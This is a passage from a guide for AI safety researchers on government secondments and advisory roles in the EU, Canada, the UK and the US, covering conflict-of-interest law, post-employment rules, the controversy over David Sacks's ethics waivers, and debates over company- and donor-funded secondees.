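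A contract is the better choice for this researcher. The nonprofit would lose a member of staff but pay nothing, and a contract can last longer. Being German might help slightly, because the Commission encourages applications from Germany and 13 other underrepresented countries, although it appoints on merit. The main drawback is that the researcher has to resign unless the nonprofit grants unpaid leave. The researcher could ask for at least a year of leave, the length of the first contract.

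An American at the same nonprofit could not take the contract. A secondment would require the Commission to waive its rules on both nationality and employers, which is very unlikely. AISI would be a more realistic choice, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs.

### Interchange Canada

Canada's scheme is much more open. Interchange Canada, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees, lets federal departments borrow people from companies, nonprofits, universities and other governments. They remain employees of their home organisation, and the two organisations agree how to share the cost. An engineer at an AI company could work in a Canadian department without resigning, which neither the American IPA nor the Commission's ordinary rules would allow.

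The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, is the obvious place for a safety researcher to ask about a secondment. The researcher should first ask whether the institute accepts people through Interchange, how long they can stay, and whether the work requires a security clearance. Foreign applicants also need to know whether their immigration status allows the assignment.

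## Advising a government while keeping another job

Someone whose employer will not lend them to a government for a year can still advise one for a few days a month or for an afternoon. They can take a part-time post, join an expert panel, give evidence to a legislature, answer a public consultation, or help officials who call with a question. The main disadvantage compared with a secondment is that advisers are often absent when officials write the policy.

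The table gives the usual terms, though individual appointments vary.

| Route | Who chooses | Pay | What advisers see | What they may disclose | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US special government employee | Agency or White House | Paid or unpaid | Whatever the work and any clearance allow | Public information only | Nobody |
| US advisory committee | Agency or president | Often expenses only | Briefings and papers, many of them public | Anything from open meetings | The president, for public reports from presidential committees |
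| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Depends on the task | Some confidential company information | Public information only | Nobody, but the Commission can act on a warning |
| UK ministerial adviser | Minister | Paid or unpaid | Whatever the department shares | Depends on the terms | Nobody, unless the minister promises a reply |
| Legislative witness | Committee | Unpaid | Mostly public material | Nearly everything, once the evidence is public | UK government, to the committee's report |
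| Consultation response | Open to anyone | Unpaid | The published proposal | Their own response | US agencies, on proposed rules |
| Informal adviser | The official who calls | Usually unpaid | Whatever the official shares | Whatever they agree | Nobody |

### Special government employees

Around 97 per cent of the roughly 40,000 special government employees sit on advisory committees, according to *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025), a summary of a bill to tighten the rules. The others include a few very powerful people.

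Under the limit of 130 days in any 365, any part of a day with substantive government work generally counts as a whole day, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees Serving on a Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). An adviser who spent an hour in a government meeting every weekday would therefore reach the limit in 26 weeks. Advisers can leave out unpaid administrative tasks, brief messages and short periods of reading away from a government office. Work for different agencies counts towards the same total.

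Going over the limit does not end the appointment. If the extra days were unexpected, the adviser keeps the same status until the 365-day period ends, and the agency then reconsiders that status.

The ethics rules apply even to unpaid advisers, and even on days when they do no government work. Before joining any deliberations, committee members must file a financial disclosure report, usually a confidential one, and attend live ethics training. They may mention the post in a biography but may not use it for private gain. The Department of Commerce also bars its advisers from being paid to teach or write about its programmes, which could affect a researcher with a paid newsletter.

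According to a letter to a special government employee, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), private employers can pay such employees for time they spend on government work. According to the Commerce briefing, private employers cannot pay advisers for that time. Anyone whose employer plans to keep paying them should get written confirmation from the agency's ethics office that this is allowed.

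### Federal advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership and to hold most of their meetings in public. Outside members usually join either as special government employees, who give their own best judgement, or as representatives, who speak for a group such as an industry or a trade union and whom the agency expects to be biased. A computer science professor would normally be a special government employee, and an AI company's policy director would normally be a representative.

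Representatives do not have to follow the government's ethics rules, but they can still face criminal charges for misusing national security information. Someone from a nonprofit should ask whether the agency wants them as a representative, because a representative is there to give the nonprofit's position even if they privately disagree with it.

Agencies do not have to follow a committee's advice. But when a committee that advises the president issues a public report, the law requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing.

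### David Sacks at the White House

President Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Press reports at the time said that the job had shrunk because Sacks did not want to give up his investment firm, Craft Ventures, or go through formal confirmation. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these reports in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Sacks became a special government employee and said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

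That plan would use up the whole limit, because half of a five-day week comes to 130 days over a year. Sacks could stay within the limit only by doing no substantive government work on his other days.

David Sacks seems to have closely watched the limit on how many days he could work for the government. Smith (2025), in *David Sacks’ rules for success in Trump’s Washington*, reported that people compared his record-keeping to that of a banker avoiding New York City taxes. Nine days later, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked him for a list of the days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 29 May 2025 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The White House said it counted only days when he worked as AI and crypto adviser. The lawmakers asked whether that included days when he answered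 official emails from California. A spokesperson denied that he had exceeded the limit, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Pushes Back on Claims of Exceeding Federal Work Cap*.

The dispute is hard to settle without a published list. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, points out that special government employees largely enforce the time limit themselves and that there is no mechanism to remove someone who overstays.

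Sacks also needed ethics waivers, because conflict-of-interest law would otherwise have barred him from working on policies that could affect his investments. He received one for crypto in March 2025 and one for AI in June, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025).

The White House counsel signed the crypto waiver, which covered policies affecting the whole industry, not disputes or contracts involving one company. By then, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. His remaining stakes in private digital asset companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, which the White House concluded was too little to affect his integrity. A percentage is a weak test for a billionaire, because even a small share of his fortune can be a lot of money. Warren also objected that nobody outside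 government could check the figures, since Sacks's financial disclosure was not public.

Sacks also sold AI holdings, including xAI and Meta, Axios (2025) reported in June. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance".

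The criticism grew in December 2025, after a New York Times investigation and just as Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped to shape, against state AI laws. Sacks replied on his podcast that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Marc Benioff of Salesforce defended him publicly. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said he was less worried about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgement, because he saw no effort to reduce AI's risks.

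Sacks's first point is reasonable, since he did give up assets he expected to grow. The second is weaker. According to Warren's letter, the crypto waiver says the White House consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. The Lever noted that Trump had dismissed the head of that office a month earlier. Sacks's investments do not prove that he shaped any policy for profit, but under the waivers, the public had to trust him without being able to check.

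Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that Sacks was leaving because his time as a special government employee had run out. That was 14 months after he started. He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he had officially chaired while at the White House. Twelve of the council's 13 members are technology executives or investors with significant interests in AI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

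Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, now has Sacks's old title of AI czar (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). But Sacks still has influence through PCAST, which the task force asked for a report on AI risk. He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and has since opposed AI companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown. Company filings show that two senior executives at Craft, his venture capital firm, are also directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation (Hashim, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, 2026). Craft says it is not involved and that its staff can serve on boards in a personal capacity.

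Thousands of people have the same legal status as Sacks and very little power, so that status does not explain his influence. Smith spoke to a dozen people who dealt with Sacks and attributed his success to loyalty to Trump, a large podcast audience, expertise in the subject and careful work with White House staff. Sacks discussed his plans with the chief of staff and the commerce secretary instead of relying only on the president. An ordinary technical expert can copy his subject expertise and his careful work with staff.

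### Expert panels and ministerial advisers in Europe

The European Commission chooses the 60 experts on the AI Act's scientific panel, who help the AI Office enforce the law. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models and declare their interests publicly. The independence rule excludes staff at frontier AI companies, but a professor can join without giving up a university post.

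Members must keep confidential information secret. They can help design ways of evaluating models, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out an evaluation. If the panel needs information from a company, it can ask the Commission to demand it.

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate, but does not have to. This is probably the best advisory post in any of the three systems for an expert who wants to warn a regulator about a dangerous model.

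British ministers can appoint outside advisers without an advertised competition. Some advise part-time for years, as Jade Leung now does, while others lead a single review. A review can be very influential if the minister agrees at the start to respond to it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, which published a response to each of the plan's 50 recommendations in January 2025.

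Members of formal scientific advisory committees have some protection against being ignored. Under the government's principles for scientific advice, a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before deciding.

The Treasury's panel on AI is more informal. Its members include senior staff from IBM, the AI firm Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank (Dunton, 2026, *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*). James Murray, then chief secretary to the Treasury, chaired its first meeting on 25 February. The members advise on spreading successful uses of AI across government, examine individual programmes and make recommendations that inform planning for the next spending review.

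The panel's remit is efficiency, so it is a poor place to raise catastrophic risk. Two of the three organisations also sell AI services, so they would benefit if departments bought more. Dunton's report mentions no fee, register of interests or obligation to reply, and anyone invited onto a similar panel should ask about all three. They should also check that the panel still meets, because the government has changed since February.

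### Giving evidence and answering consultations

Legislative committees invite witnesses, often on the advice of their staff. In Congress, the majority party chooses most of them and the minority usually chooses at least one. Committees do not pay witnesses for their evidence, but may cover their travel. For House hearings, witnesses from outside government must disclose relevant federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments.

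A witness at a hearing can put a fact on the public record, but usually gets only five minutes for an opening statement. Conversations with staff beforehand can matter more. A witness who suggests three good questions for the member to ask a company may achieve more than one who uses the opening statement to describe AI in general.

British select committees also publish calls for written evidence, which anyone can answer. This is the easiest way for an unknown researcher to get noticed, because committee staff read the submissions when looking for witnesses. The committee normally publishes what it accepts, so contributors who want something kept confidential must ask first. The government is expected to reply to a committee's report within about two months, but not to individual witnesses.

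Anyone can respond to a government consultation, but the government's legal duty to address responses varies. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must respond to significant comments before making the rule final, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency does not. Agencies have no such duty when they only request information. British departments aim to publish a response within 12 weeks of a consultation closing, but the response often summarises hundreds of submissions in a few pages.

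The most useful submissions explain what would go wrong under the current wording and propose a replacement that an official can paste into a draft. For example, a comment on a rule for "frontier models" could show that the rule's definition would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power, then suggest a definition that would cover it.

### Becoming someone officials call

Experts give much technical advice by phone or email, without being appointed to a position. In the US, this is partly because an agency that sets up a group of outsiders to give collective advice may have to follow the legal rules for advisory committees. An official can ask several people for their individual views without following those rules.

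According to one anonymous person who works in policy, outsiders who become trusted technical advisers usually start with a policy fellowship, research that informs policy or an ordinary technical job, and gradually earn a reputation for being helpful. In a young field, a few years may be enough to become a leading expert on a narrow subject, such as how governments could monitor the computing power that AI developers use, but generalists can succeed too. The same person recommends accepting opportunities to advise, being pleasant to deal with and respecting confidences, and says that advisers in the US do not need to be citizens.

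A narrow specialism helps because officials remember people by subject. Thousands of people know about AI, but there may be only three an official can reach within hours who have tested whether models can find software flaws. RAND, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI all publish this kind of technical research, and a doctoral student can do it too.

Suppose a congressional aide writes on a Tuesday morning to ask whether 30 days is long enough to test a new model before release. The aide's boss has a meeting about it on Wednesday, so a good adviser replies on Tuesday afternoon, because even a better answer on Friday would be too late for the meeting. In less than a page, the adviser explains which tests fit into 30 days and which do not, how sure they are, and what change to the bill would fix the problem. They also name someone who disagrees.

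Accuracy matters more as the relationship goes on. An aide who repeats a wrong figure in front of a senator is unlikely to call the adviser again, so advisers should say when they do not know and correct mistakes quickly, even embarrassing ones. They should also tell the official about any employer, client or funder with an interest in the answer, because an official who learns of such an interest later may doubt all the earlier advice.

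US law limits how much charities can lobby, and an adviser at a charity who comments on a specific bill can be counted as lobbying. Technical advice does not count if it answers a written request from a legislative committee. A request from a single member or aide is not enough, so the charity should ask the committee for a written request.

### When advising works better than a secondment

Advising suits people with rare knowledge that officials need only occasionally. A specialist in securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, might spend two days helping a department write a security standard. If they joined the department for a year, they could have little to do after the first month. Advisers can also help several governments at once, and many can keep criticising policy in public, which secondees normally cannot do.

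A secondment works better than part-time advising when a policy needs someone to chase colleagues, rewrite drafts and notice when a crucial sentence is cut. An adviser who comes in once a month may not learn of the cut until the government has published the final version. People who hope to build or manage a testing programme should therefore try to work inside government.

Some advisory work only appears to have influence. A department may invite experts after ministers have decided, or appoint respected people to a panel to reassure the public. The members may enjoy meeting ministers and not realise for months that nobody is using their advice. Warning signs include meetings with no draft to discuss, papers that arrive the night before, and an official in charge who cannot say which decision the panel will inform.

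Before joining an advisory panel, an expert should ask what the government will decide, when, and who will write the first draft. They should also ask whether the panel can publish its advice and whether members can record a disagreement. If the answers are vague, the expert could offer to comment on one document first and see what changes as a result. Safety researchers have particular reason to be careful, since a minister can cite their involvement as evidence that a policy is safe even if the department ignored all their advice.

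## Conflicts of interest during a placement and restrictions after it

People on placements often own shares in an AI company, draw a salary from another organisation, or expect to return to one. Any of these can create a conflict of interest, where a private interest could affect an official's work or give others good reason to suspect that it has. American officials who ignore a conflict can go to prison. Britain relies mostly on declarations, employment contracts and rules about later jobs, and has few ways to punish someone who breaks those rules after leaving.

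### The American criminal statutes

Five sections of the federal criminal code cover most conflicts of interest. Breaking one of these laws can mean a fine and up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person did it wilfully.

| Section | What it bars | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | Working on a matter in which one has a financial interest | Testing a model while owning shares in its developer |
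| 209 | Taking outside pay for government work | Accepting a donor's top-up to a federal salary |
| 203 | Taking pay for representing someone before the government, even if a colleague does the representing | Sharing the fee a business partner earned by pressing an agency for a contract |
| 205 | Representing someone before the government while in office, even unpaid | Asking an agency to fund one's old lab, as a favour |
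| 207 | Some contacts with the government on someone else's behalf after leaving | Arguing a company's side over a test one worked on |

Section 208 is the provision most likely to affect AI researchers. It counts the interests of the official's spouse, young children and outside employer as well as their own, along with those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. A government tester who starts job talks with OpenAI therefore has to stop working on OpenAI's models. The ban covers decisions about one company and rules for a small group, such as frontier AI developers, but not very broad policies, such as a national plan for teaching people to use AI.

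An agency can waive section 208 in advance if the official discloses the interest and it is too small to affect their integrity. Regulations also exempt diversified funds and small holdings in listed companies. The limit for small holdings has long been $15,000 for a matter involving one company, but the exemption does not cover shares in a company that is still private.

Section 209 applies to both the official who takes the money and whoever pays it. It exempts special government employees and unpaid officials. It also lets officials stay in a former employer's pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan. Shares received under such a plan may therefore be legal under section 209 but still create a conflict under section 208.

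Whether a payment is legal can depend on when it is made. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that Boeing had not broken section 209 by giving executives lump sums before they joined the government. An AI company could do the same for a departing engineer, but under ethics regulations a large special payment can bar the engineer for two years from working on government matters that involve the company.

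Even modest financial help from outside government can break the law once someone is in office. The US Department of Justice refused to let former employers pay the Washington rent of White House Fellows, who spend a year working for senior officials. Since 1979 the law has let outsiders cover the actual moving costs of people on some short official fellowships, but it has no similar exception for rent.

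Section 207 restricts what former officials may do in a new job but does not stop them from taking it. Someone who ran the government's test of a particular model could probably never contact officials on a company's behalf to influence them about that test. Managers face a two-year ban on such contact about specific cases that their staff handled during the manager's last year. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency about anything for one year, and the most senior face wider bans for two years. Work behind the scenes is usually legal, so a former tester could help a company draft its reply to the government but could not call officials about it.

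### How the statutes apply to assignees and fellows

Someone on a detail under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) is still an employee of their university or nonprofit, but they also count as a federal employee under all five conflict-of-interest sections of the US Code. The Act allows the home employer to keep paying their normal salary. A bonus for taking the assignment would be much riskier, since it would look like outside pay for government work.

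Because section 208 also covers the home employer's interests, a professor on assignment cannot help decide on a grant to their own university. A researcher from an evaluation organization should not help choose which evaluators the agency hires. Such limits could rule out the work the person knows most about, so it is best to discuss them before agreeing on the job description.

At USGS, people on assignment receive ethics training when they join and every year after. They must file a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and update it annually. Their pay determines whether the disclosure is public.

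Which rules apply to fellows depends on who employs them. Presidential Innovation Fellows are federal employees, so all five sections apply to them directly. A nonprofit that pays a fellow to work in an agency needs a legal basis, most often an IPA detail. Sections 208 and 209 cover only the executive branch, and Congress's own ethics rules let outside organisations pay fellows, within limits.

Company staff can sometimes join the government through an official exchange. The US Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations* lets them keep their company pay but makes them subject to all five sections. An engineer on exchange from Google therefore could not test Google's models, and probably could not help write rules for frontier developers. Anyone offered such an exchange should check that the agency can still start one. The Defense Department's exchanges last three months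 to a year and can be extended by up to another year, but the US Code allows no new assignments after 31 December 2026.

### The British rules during a placement

Like civil servants, secondees must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids favouring a home employer or using official information for private gain. A colleague who suspects a breach can complain to the department and then to the Civil Service Commission.

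Officials must declare any business interests or shares, whether their own or those of close family, that their work could benefit. The department can then tell them to sell the shares or stay out of certain decisions. Owning the shares is not a crime, but officials who ignore these instructions can be dismissed.

The department, not the Commission, must check for conflicts of interest before it appoints someone by exception. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) found departments doing this. Under one policy, people declared real or perceived conflicts to their director and agreed how to manage them. The review also recommended that every request form cover conflicts thoroughly. Secondees should not assume they have no conflict just because the form is short.

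### The British rules after leaving

The business appointment rules cover jobs officials take after leaving the civil service. They are meant to stop officials from favouring a possible future employer, and companies from buying contacts or secrets. The table follows the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated on 13 October 2025.

| Last post | How long the rules last | Which jobs need approval | Who decides |
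|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or director general | Two years | All | Prime Minister, on the Commission's advice |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those that meet a trigger | Department |
| More junior official | Usually one year, exceptionally two | Those that meet a trigger | Department |
| Special adviser | One or two years, depending on rank | All, except a job with their party | Department's permanent secretary |

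Officials must apply before joining a new employer if they have had dealings with it in the past two years, made decisions affecting it, or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. These conditions cover most moves from an AI testing team to an AI company. A scientist who had tested only Google's models would still need to apply before joining OpenAI, because they might know Google's commercial secrets.

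Officials who need approval must get it before they accept or announce a new job. The Civil Service Commission's *BARs Policy Review* lists the usual conditions as bans on lobbying the government, working on bids for its contracts, and using confidential information. Some people also have to wait before they start. Permanent secretaries normally wait at least three months, and the maximum wait is two years.

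A three-month wait without pay would cost someone on £105,000 a year £26,250. Departments should try to find the person other work during the wait. If there is none, they can consider paying the person, but they have to consult the Cabinet Office about any payment. A specialist should ask about this when joining, because it may be harder to negotiate after they have resigned.

The rules are less clear for people on loan to the government, because they list civil servants seconded to other organisations but do not specifically mention people seconded in. The UK government's *Letter to Lord Pickles* (2022) said departments explained to inward secondees, when they joined, how the rules applied to them. Secondees should get this explanation in writing, especially if they might move to a different employer when the secondment ends.

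### Who enforces the British rules

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba) used to advise on the most senior cases, but the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving directors general, permanent secretaries and the most senior special advisers. Applications from former ministers go to Sir Laurie Magnus, the adviser on ministerial standards. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications from officials, and the Commission planned to start auditing this work in 2026, according to *Advising on exits* by Stuart (2025), who heads the Commission.

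Acoba's last chair, Isabel Doverty, did not think moving the work to new bodies was enough. In a letter reported in *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025), she called for departments to deal with conflicts of interest from the day someone joins, rather than when they are about to leave. She also wanted rules that suited specialists who join for a short time. Both changes would help AISI, which hires people on two-year contracts and knows that many will go to AI companies afterwards.

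Doverty also wanted penalties for officials who break the rules. Former ministers who do so can now lose money. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). The Civil Service Commission asked the public for ideas on sanctions as part of its review, which was due to finish by the autumn. In November the Institute for Government was still calling for change, in *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*. Anyone leaving in 2027 should check whether the rules have changed.

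For now, publicity is the main deterrent. The government tells the new employer about any conditions and publishes advice on senior officials, but much less about junior ones. A scientist who used a rival company's test results in a new job would be very hard to catch.

### A researcher with shares in a company whose models they would test

Suppose a researcher left a private frontier AI company three months ago with shares worth $500,000 that cost them $100,000. NIST's AI testing centre and AISI have each offered them a one-year job testing models, including their old company's. In either country, the researcher should disclose the shares before accepting. They then have four options.

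| Option | At NIST | At AISI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Removes the financial interest, but not the recent job | Removes the financial interest; the department decides about the recent job | Tax and any later rise in the shares |
| Recusal | Required by law if they keep the shares without a waiver | Agreed with the department | Less useful work |
| Waiver | Needs a written decision in advance | The department accepts the shares, perhaps with conditions | Less trust in the test results |
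| Refusal | The centre or the researcher turns the post down | The same | The researcher loses the post and the government loses the expertise |

Selling the shares for $500,000 would produce a gain of $400,000. If the tax rate is 25 per cent, the researcher pays $100,000 in tax and keeps $400,000. They also miss out on any later increase, which would be another $500,000 if the shares doubled in value.

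A US official who has to sell assets because of a conflict of interest can sometimes postpone the capital gains tax by getting a certificate of divestiture before the sale and putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees cannot use this, and someone on an IPA detail should not assume they can. Britain has no general equivalent.

A seconded researcher who owns shares in a private company may not be able to sell them, because the company can restrict who buys its shares. Moving them into a blind trust would not remove the conflict of interest, since the researcher would still know what was in it. If the company is listed, the researcher should sell before starting work, because selling after seeing an unpublished test result could be insider dealing.

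Under US ethics rules, officials normally stay out of matters directly involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless the agency gives permission. The researcher left three months ago, so even after selling the shares, they would normally have to wait another nine months, which is most of the placement, to test the company's models. They could work on rules for the whole industry in the meantime. AISI could set a shorter period or have a colleague check the researcher's work.

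Recusal costs the researcher no money, but it limits their work. If the team divides its time equally between four companies, the researcher would miss a quarter of the testing, or three months' work in a one-year post. They could miss more, because a test that kept a rival's model off the market might raise the value of their shares, and so might a method that the team used on every company. In the US, the ethics office would have to decide whether these effects were direct and predictable enough to require recusal.

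A waiver would let the researcher do the whole job, but it would be hard to justify for shares worth several times their salary. It would also make the results less credible, because if the researcher found the company's model safe, competitors could reasonably ask whether $500,000 in shares had affected the finding. David Sacks's waivers attracted similar criticism, even though his job did not involve signing off test results.

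Selling their stake in the company is the best choice for researchers who can afford it. Recusal could work for a junior scientist in a large team, but not for a head of testing, who cannot stay out of a quarter of the team's work. If neither is possible, the researcher could help the government on a subject that does not affect the company, or work for an independent evaluator that accepts the conflict and publicly discloses it.

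None of these options works as well for someone still employed by the company. A secondee from OpenAI would have an interest in OpenAI even after selling every share, because the company would still pay their salary and decide their next promotion. A testing body that needs an OpenAI engineer's help should limit it to a narrow technical question and keep the engineer away from decisions about OpenAI and its rivals.

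### Staff on loan to DSIT

The most detailed British dispute concerns DSIT, the department that ran AI policy until July 2026. The news site openDemocracy reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a think tank and consultancy, had hired a senior official who led government AI work and then lent her straight back to her old job. openDemocracy called this a possible loophole in the rules against lobbying former colleagues.

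The official was Laura Gilbert, who founded the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. She told openDemocracy (2026) that the Ellison Institute of Technology, not TBI, had seconded her for a short handover to her interim replacement while her team moved into DSIT. TBI also said she had agreed to help with the move. She left after four months and became TBI's head of AI. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes her as an Ellison Institute employee who spent one day a week on secondment to TBI and another at DSIT. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, created the Ellison Institute and is a major donor to TBI.

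A handover is a good reason to bring someone back for a few months, and there is no evidence that Gilbert used her return to lobby for anyone. But the case exposes a gap in the business appointment rules, which limit what former officials can say to the government from outside, while a secondee gives advice from inside as part of the job. A department that borrows back a former official could close this gap by treating the secondment as a new appointment, with its own conflict check and published terms.

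TBI also paid for Tom Westgarth, a senior policy adviser, to work in DSIT for 11 months from November 2024. He said on his LinkedIn page that he had advised on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. TBI said he had announced the secondment himself at the time.

Faculty, a British AI company, lent a mid-level employee to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for four months from October 2024. It had also lent someone to Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, for one day a week over two months during that year's election campaign. Labour put the value of that help at £36,000, or about £600 an hour by openDemocracy's calculation. Kyle became the minister in charge of DSIT after the election. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6 million and £4.5 million, but they came from the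 education and housing departments, so they do not show that the DSIT secondment brought in business. The government would not explain what the secondee did at DSIT, and Faculty did not comment.

Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, argued that staff from TBI and the Ellison Institute should not help write technology policy. The government replied that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, that it did not favour individual companies, and that its usual ethics rules applied to secondees. The reply would be more convincing if the government had also said which decisions the secondees stayed out of.

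### The Treasury's refusal to name companies

The Treasury took in 41 secondees and sent out 33 between October 2025 and September 2026. It refused to tell the journalist Ramsay where they had come from and gone to, saying that full details of individual secondments would be personal data (Ramsay, 2026, *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it*). Ramsay had not asked for personal details and has appealed.

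The Treasury's argument is reasonable if a firm is so small that naming it would identify the secondee. But the Treasury had given Ramsay the names of the organisations a year earlier, and the civil service's standard secondment agreement lets departments disclose a secondee's name and employer. In the earlier list, every secondee from outside the public sector came from a financial or professional services firm, and one was a lobbyist for the financial industry. John McDonnell, a Labour MP and former shadow chancellor, said that "ludicrous decisions like this" made people more suspicious of corporate influence.

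The figures do not show how many of the 41 came from companies or whether any worked on AI. Other departments could use the same argument to justify a refusal, and then nobody outside government could tell whether an AI company had helped write the rules for its own products.

### Meta's money for government AI fellows

Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to place specialists in the Incubator for AI for a year (Horton, 2025, *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*). The first five fellows were four university academics and a data scientist from the Turing Institute. They were to build open-source tools for areas such as national security, transport, healthcare and policing, according to Dunton (2026, *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*).

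One worry is that the gift wins Meta goodwill from a government that also regulates it. Another is that it steers the government towards technology that suits Meta. When Meta announced the grant, it had built much of its AI strategy on openly released models. According to C2D3, the fellowship's aims include improving government skills in open-source technology and producing prominent examples of its use.

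The minister responsible, Ian Murray, described the fellows as British talent who would help improve public services. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, said placing experts "at the heart of government institutions" would speed up change, but neither he nor Murray addressed what Meta might gain.

The arrangement is still safer than most company secondments. Meta does not employ any of the five fellows, the money goes through another institution, and the fellows build tools rather than regulate AI companies. Open-source tools can benefit the government regardless of who paid for them. The main risk is that a fellow's project will make one company's models the default before a department has to choose between suppliers. The department could reduce that risk by testing each tool with several companies' models.

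### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, largely with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Critics argued that one group of donors was pushing Congress to focus on catastrophic risks rather than present harms, such as biased algorithms. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might benefit if a licensing law kept smaller competitors out.

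Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme helped fill a shortage of technical staff and did not tell fellows what to recommend. Congressional offices choose and supervise their own fellows, but Horizon selects the candidates, so a funder could influence policy by paying for one kind of expert and not another.

Horizon has grown a lot since then and added its Rapid Response programme for the executive branch. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Republicans have also begun to target donor-funded experts, as Senator Ted Cruz did when he criticised IPA assignments.

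The 2023 claim that catastrophic risk is the private concern of a few donors no longer looks right, now that a Republican White House asks companies to let the government test models before release. The 2023 objection to the funding is as strong as it was, because Congress still relies on outsiders to pay for some of its AI expertise.

### Does outside funding buy influence?

Critics argue that a secondment can give an employer influence over policy even if nobody takes a bribe. A secondee learns how the government makes decisions, gets to know the people who make them, and takes this knowledge back to the employer. Secondees may also sincerely share their employer's views, which is often why they work there. A company that can lend five people will therefore bring its assumptions into more meetings than a charity that cannot spare one.

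Supporters of secondments reply that the government would make worse decisions without them. The Civil Service Commission's 2024 review gives the example of a department that borrowed an engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely. None of its own staff had that skill, and it could not match industry salaries. Refusing such help would not necessarily make the department more independent, because officials who cannot assess a company's technical argument may have to accept it.

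Both sides have a good case, but supporters of secondments sometimes overstate the argument from expertise. The government's need for people who understand AI doesn't show that companies or donors should pay them. A government that spent more on specialist salaries, as AISI does, would need fewer secondees. Until then, a secondment is easiest to justify when the skill is rare, the task is technical and the home employer has nothing to gain from the result, and hardest to justify when a company lends someone to write rules for its own industry.

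Each safeguard deals with a different worry, so relying on a single one leaves most of the problem in place.

| Worry | Safeguard that helps most | What it does not solve |
|---|---|---|
| The secondee favours their home employer | Declarations and recusal | A general sympathy for the industry |
| A funder decides which experts the government hears from | Several funders, or open recruitment with public money | Officials may still prefer people who agree with them |
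| The secondee takes secrets home | Confidentiality terms and limits on later work | Breaches are hard to detect |
| The public cannot see who is paying | Publishing the employer, funder and task | The conflict still exists |
| The government becomes dependent on loans | Permanent specialist posts at competitive pay | Hiring takes time and money |

Publishing the arrangement is the easiest of these safeguards, and the person on placement can often take the first step without waiting for the host. Before the placement, they can ask for permission to publish a short statement of who employs them, who funds the post, what they will work on and which decisions they will stay out of. If the host refuses, it should be able to explain why.

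## What placements achieve and how they go wrong

A placement can waste a year even when it involves no conflicts of interest. American auditors and British reviewers have studied temporary staff and outside recruits for decades, but they mostly looked at what these people cost, how long they stayed and what officials thought of them. They learned much less about whether these people's work improved any policy.

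### What American auditors found

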